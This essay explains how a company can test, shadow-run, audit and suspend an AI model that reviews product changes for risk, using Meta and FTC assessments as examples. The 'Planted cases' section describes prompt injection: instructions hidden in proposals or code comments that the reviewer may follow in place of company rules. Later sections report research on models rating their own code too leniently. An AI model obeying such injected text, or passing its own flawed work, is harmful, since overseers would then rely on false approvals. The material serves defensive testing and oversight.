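A test set is a collection of past changes for which the company knows the right decision. The obvious sources are production incidents, privacy complaints and security reports traced to a particular change. The set should also include near misses, such as a launch that a reviewer stopped or a flaw that a tester found the day before release. It also needs many harmless changes, because an automated reviewer that flags everything would get a perfect score on a set of only risky changes.

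Each test case should contain only what the company knew before launch. If the file mentions a later complaint, it reveals the answer. Famous breaches make poor test cases because a language model's training data may include accounts of them. The company should also keep its most recent cases away from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the reviewer until it got those cases right.

Records of past incidents leave out harms that nobody noticed, reported or connected to a launch. Even code faults can go unrecorded. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers at Meta may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that when several changes are made close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident.

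Unrecorded harms can make an automated reviewer look much better than it is. Suppose a company's launches cause 100 outages and 100 privacy harms, and the company records 90 of the outages but only 10 of the privacy harms. Its reviewer would catch 90% of the outages and 30% of the privacy harms. When tested on the 100 recorded harms, the reviewer catches 81 outages and 3 privacy harms, so its measured recall is 84%. Its recall on all 200 harms is 60%.

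To correct this, the company has to write test cases for the harms it rarely hears about, because more incident records of the same kind would not help. These cases should draw on complaints, incidents at other companies and people who work with victims, such as staff at domestic violence charities. The company should also report the reviewer's recall separately for each type of harm.

### Shadow mode

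The next step is to run the reviewer in shadow mode on live proposals. It records a decision on each one, but the people who make the real decision don't see it, because automation bias would lead them to agree with it more often than they should. Live proposals include half-completed forms, missing documents, and products unlike anything in the test set.

When the person and the machine disagree, someone has to find out which was right, but nobody has a reason to look again at a change both approved. Shadow mode alone therefore can't reveal a risk that both missed. To find such risks, the company should give a random sample of these agreed approvals to, say, three other reviewers, who work separately and see neither the earlier decisions nor one another's.

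A majority vote is a poor way to settle the panel's disagreements. If one of three reviewers objects to a location feature, she may be the only one who knows how stalkers use such features. The three should record their judgements separately, then examine the evidence for the objection together. Comparing their separate judgements also shows how often one qualified person misses a risk that another finds, which is a fairer standard for the automated reviewer than catching every risk.

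Meta writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares an AI content moderation system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and that it deploys the system only when it consistently does better than current methods.

Shadow mode takes a long time to produce evidence about rare harms. If 2% of proposals are risky, the company needs about 3,000 proposals to get 60 risky ones. It would need about 35,000 at a rate of 0.17%, which was the rate of severe faults in Meta's 2023 test of its risk score. A trial also does not show how product teams will behave once the automated reviewer makes the decisions, because they will then have a reason to learn which answers get approved. The company should therefore let the reviewer approve only a small class of changes at first.

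### Planted cases

Planting cases known to be bad lets a team test the reviewer without waiting for rare harms to occur. The most informative cases come in pairs that differ in a single fact. For example, one version of a proposal makes a teenager's location visible to friends, and the other makes it visible to everyone. A reviewer that approves both has missed the change in who can see the location, and one that blocks both may be reacting to the word "location". The test set should include at least one case with a dangerous value for each setting that affects safety.

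The cases should go through the ordinary intake process so that they test the form and the code checks as well as the model. The company has to label them in a separate record.

Security specialists should prepare some planted cases that test whether the reviewing model can be manipulated. A proposal, code comment or attached document can contain instructions that the model may follow instead of the company's rules. An employee could put them there deliberately, or they could arrive in code from outside the company. It is safer if no approval depends on the model's reading alone. Conventional software can compare a list of permissions with the approved list without interpreting the surrounding text, so instructions in that text don't affect the comparison.

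### When one model writes, describes and reviews a change

Planted cases are especially important when one model does several jobs. Suppose an AI agent writes a feature on the mistaken assumption that another system has already excluded under-18s. The same model enters on the intake form that children can't use the feature. It then reviews the change and approves it because the form matches the design document, which leaves the company with three matching records that all contain the same mistake.

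Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of answers to multiple-choice questions. On one, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

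Buying the second model from another company may help less than expected. After controlling for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed more often than models from different developers by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

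*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger overlap in errors. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Escalating whenever any model objects keeps the majority from outvoting the one model that is right, but it adds false alarms. If 15 models each independently flagged 5% of harmless changes, they would together flag 54% of them, and three such models would flag 14%.

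Exam results don't apply directly to risk review. A reviewer either approves or rejects a change, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree. The company needs to know how often the second model misses the same risky changes as the first. Suppose each model misses 20 of 100 planted risky changes. If their errors were independent, both would miss about four of the same changes, and the second model would catch about 16 of the first model's misses. If both miss 12 of the same changes, the second model catches only eight, half as many as expected.

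A model may also be too lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models and found that they often rated code and actions as safer or more correct when they had just produced them. In one comparison, a correct piece of code got a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time when the model reviewed the code in a fresh conversation. That fell to 89% when the model rated the code immediately after writing it. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help.

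Standard tests can miss this leniency. The bias was often weak or absent when the models rated fixed examples written by another model, so a company that tests its reviewer only on stored examples may overestimate how well the reviewer will judge code it wrote itself. Reviewing the work in a fresh conversation largely avoids the problem. But Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and don't know how large the effect is in long, realistic projects.

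*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some apparent favouritism is poor judgement. The study re-examined earlier experiments in which models chose between their own answer and another model's. For questions the judging model had got wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong answer from a third model. Judges often favoured the third model's answer too, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. A model that can't solve a problem may be a weak judge of anyone's solution, so changing the reviewer won't help if the problem is equally difficult for the new one. This is consistent with the results of Khullar and colleagues, who kept the work the same and changed how the model encountered it.

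A company can measure leniency for each combination of writer and reviewer. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses a bias coefficient, which is the average of the reviewer's verdict minus the test result, where each is scored 1 for correct code and 0 for faulty code. If a reviewer accepts eight of ten programs and only five pass their tests, the coefficient is 0.3. The company should also count wrong approvals separately, because a wrong approval and a wrong rejection cancel out in the average.

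| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model in a fresh conversation | Leniency towards work it has just produced | The model's own misconceptions |
| A different model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes that both models make |
| Deterministic checks (fixed rules in conventional software) | Every breach of a rule that the software can test | Harms that no rule covers |
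| Facts taken from code and settings | False or incomplete answers on the form | Plans and misuse that leave no trace in the code |
| Human review of random samples | Mistakes that all the models share | Rare harms outside the sample, and risks the reviewer doesn't recognise |

In the example of the feature for under-18s, a second model might well accept the form, but trying to open the feature with a teenager's test account would expose the mistake immediately. Facts from the running product and deterministic checks should therefore come first, because they don't depend on any model's interpretation. A second model is also useful for questions that no rule settles, and having people review a sample of cases is the main way to find what all the automated checks have missed.

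### Auditing a random sample of approvals

Once the reviewer can approve changes, people have to re-examine a random sample of its approvals. Meta says it audits automated decisions on projects that no person assessed, but such an audit's value depends on its size and on how many of the reviewer's misses the auditors can recognise. The auditors should work from the original material and see the AI's reasons only after reaching their own view.

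Suppose a company audits 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and finds no missed risks. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the company approves 20,000 changes a year, up to 20 of them could be harmful. One miss in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, or 32 changes a year.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every missed risk they examine. If they catch only 60%, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.6 × *n*), where *n* is the number of audits. The company then needs 5,000 audits to bring the limit down to 0.1%. If they catch 45%, it needs almost 6,700. Planted cases can measure the auditors' catch rate, as they do for reviewers.

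At half an hour each, 3,000 audits take 1,500 hours and 5,000 take 2,500. One person auditing for six hours a day would need about a year to do 3,000. A company that audits 100 approvals a year and finds nothing wrong has shown only that its miss rate is probably below 3%, which could still mean up to 600 harmful changes in 20,000 approvals.

Auditors should sample more heavily where a miss would do more harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 approved changes involve personal data and the rest are routine. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of the personal-data changes, and if all 150 were sound, the limit on their miss rate would be 2%, or 20 changes. The company could instead audit all 1,000 and sample only 2,000 of the routine ones. If it found no misses, the limit for routine changes would rise to 0.15%, or about 28 misses, but the only personal-data misses left would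 be those the auditors overlooked.

The company then has to weight the results, because each audited routine change represents 9.5 routine changes. If auditors find five misses among the 1,000 personal-data changes and two among the 2,000 routine ones, the best estimate for the year is 5 + 2 × 9.5 = 24 misses. Treating the 3,000 audited changes as a simple random sample would give 47.

### Tracing, retesting and suspending

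Audits will still miss some harmful changes, so the company should trace every incident back to the approval that allowed it. For each approval, it should keep a record of the form, the code, the risk score and threshold, and the versions of the model and rules in use at the time. Investigators can then tell whether the team left out a fact, a rule was missing, or the model misread the evidence. They should also search for other approvals with the same weakness and add each incident to the reviewer's test cases.

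Any change to the model, its instructions, the company's policy or the threshold calls for a retest, because earlier results apply to a system the company no longer uses. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports one such change at Meta, which had been using Google's Gemini for content moderation and support and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

A retest should compare the old and new models case by case, because a model with a higher overall score can still miss risks that the old one caught. Suppose the old model caught 90 of 100 risky cases and the new one catches 92. The new model may have caught eight that the old one missed and missed six that the old one caught. Someone should examine those six before the switch, since one could be a feature that exposes teenagers' locations. After the test set, the new version should run in shadow mode while the old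 one still makes the decisions. If an outside supplier can change the model without notice, the company should insist on a fixed version or run a short daily test to detect changes.

When a policy changes, people have to relabel the affected test cases before testing the reviewer again. For example, if a company shortens the permitted retention of location data from 30 days to seven, some of the answers in its test set will become wrong.

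The company should also decide in advance when automatic approval will stop. After an incident, the product teams that depend on fast approvals will argue that it was exceptional, and they may be right, but nobody can judge that fairly with launches waiting. RADAR already has part of such a system, since a runbook needs a clean 60-day record to qualify, and Meta can pause automation for any use that triggers a safety incident. For risk reviews, the rules might look like this:

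| Event | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| An audit or incident reveals a severe missed risk | Stop automatic approval for that class of change the same day and search for similar approvals |
| The reviewer approves a planted case with severe harm | Stop that class until the reviewer passes a new test |
| The upper limit on the miss rate rises above the agreed figure | Lower the threshold so that more changes go to people |
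| Someone changes the model or policy without a retest | Go back to the last tested version, or to shadow mode |
| Audits fall behind schedule | Cut the number of automatic approvals until the auditors catch up |

Shutting down the system after any miss would be too strict. If the true miss rate were 0.05%, 3,000 error-free audits would have a 78% chance of finding at least one miss. The company would shut down the system in most years even though its miss rate was half the 0.1% target. It makes more sense to shut it down only after a severe miss and use the miss rate to adjust the threshold.

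Someone outside the product organisation should have the power to suspend automatic approval, and the company needs people to take over the work. If automatic approval handles 50 changes a day, reviewing them by hand would take about four full-time reviewers. Without spare reviewers, executives will be tempted to keep a faulty system running. Suspending automatic approval for one class of changes at a time makes the rule easier to follow.

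### What Meta's 13% leaves out

Even a well-run test can mislead if the company reports only an average. Meta's figures on content moderation illustrate the problem, and it has published more of them than it has on product risk review. Moderation is a different kind of decision, though, because a moderator judges a post that already exists and the user can appeal.

Meta reports that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more real violations. But employees who spoke anonymously to The Guardian said the systems misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Meta's figures come from internal tests that have not been independently checked, and Infobae notes that the available accounts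 do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included.

Both accounts could be true. In this invented test of 1,000 posts, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but more than twice as many outside English:

| Language | Posts | People's mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 90 (10%) | 63 (7%) |
| Other languages | 100 | 10 (10%) | 24 (24%) |
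| All | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

Nobody outside Meta can tell whether its results look like this. Meta says the new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but they could still make many mistakes in some of those languages. The Decoder reports that the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may do worse in languages where those decisions were few or poor.

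The total number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that wrongful removals will rise if the company acts on more content, even if its precision stays the same. If an AI made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 50% more decisions, its total mistakes would rise by about 30%.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gave the company's first worldwide figures for the precision of its removals. Social Media Today quotes them as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to 13 of every 100 Instagram removals were wrong. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much lower because it counts mistakes as a share of all content, not just removals, but 0.1% of 100 billion posts is still 100 million. Neither figure measures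 the harmful posts that Meta left up, which correspond to the risks that an automated reviewer misses.

Outside counts have weaknesses too. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 210 in all of 2025. The increase may be due to more people reporting incidents to the group, and the count doesn't show that each removal was a mistake or that AI caused it. Of 296 cases in which the user was known to have appealed, only 98 had a documented response. A company that estimates its errors from successful appeals will undercount them if many appeals go unanswered.

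For product reviews, the company should set a maximum miss rate for each important type of product, market and group of users. With only one overall limit, the automated reviewer could pass by doing well on thousands of button colours while doing poorly on features for teenagers.

### Who checks the auditors

Auditors miss risks too, and one way to estimate how many is to have two of them review the same sample separately. Suppose one finds 12 risks that the automated reviewer missed and the other finds 10, with eight in common. Together they have found 14. The second auditor found eight of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If her 10 are also two thirds of all the missed risks, there are about 15 in total, and about one is still undiscovered. The method assumes that the two auditors' chances of spotting a risk are independent. If both lack the same expertise, the real total will be higher.

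Internal auditors may also hesitate to criticise a system their executives have praised. Outsiders have more freedom, but an outside audit can mean little if the company defines the test, as Facebook's assessments under FTC orders show. PwC (2018), the accounting firm that assessed Facebook under the 2012 order, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" in the two years to February 2017. PwC had examined an assertion by Facebook's management against criteria specific to the company.

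EPIC (2018) pointed out that this assessment came after Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users. According to MIT Technology Review, Facebook had learned of the problem in late 2015, within the period that PwC covered. It isn't known whether anyone told PwC.

The 2020 order barred the assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions. Meta hired the consulting firm Protiviti as assessor, which reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme in July 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). A letter published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay quotes the assessor as finding that repairs would need "substantial additional work".

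In 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it proposed stricter terms. One of these terms would have stopped Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's programme had no material gaps. In its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*, the FTC alleges that the deficiencies in the programme posed substantial risks to the public. Outsiders can't judge how serious they were, because the public version of the FTC's order is heavily redacted, as WSGR Data Advisor (2023) notes. Meta called the FTC's action baseless and said it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme. It has also argued that a federal court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

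The contrast between the PwC and Protiviti assessments shows that an assessor hired by the company can report serious problems. It doesn't prove that the new rules produced a tougher assessment, because the two firms examined different periods and programmes. And when a report is secret, the public still depends on the regulator to act.

In August 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement that gives outsiders more control over how Meta is audited. Meta and a committee of states choose the auditor together, and the auditor publishes executive summaries and reviews Meta's plans to correct material gaps, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026) adds that the auditor gets broad access to company information and can communicate directly with the attorneys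 general. The audit covers Meta's new protections for young people, such as age checks and time limits, and may not extend to automated risk reviews.

An auditor of those reviews would need similar access and should draw its own random sample from the complete log of automatic approvals. It should also plant its own cases without telling the team that runs the reviewer which ones they are. The published summary could then give the number of approvals audited, the misses found for each type of harm, and the share of planted cases the auditors themselves caught, without revealing any unreleased product.
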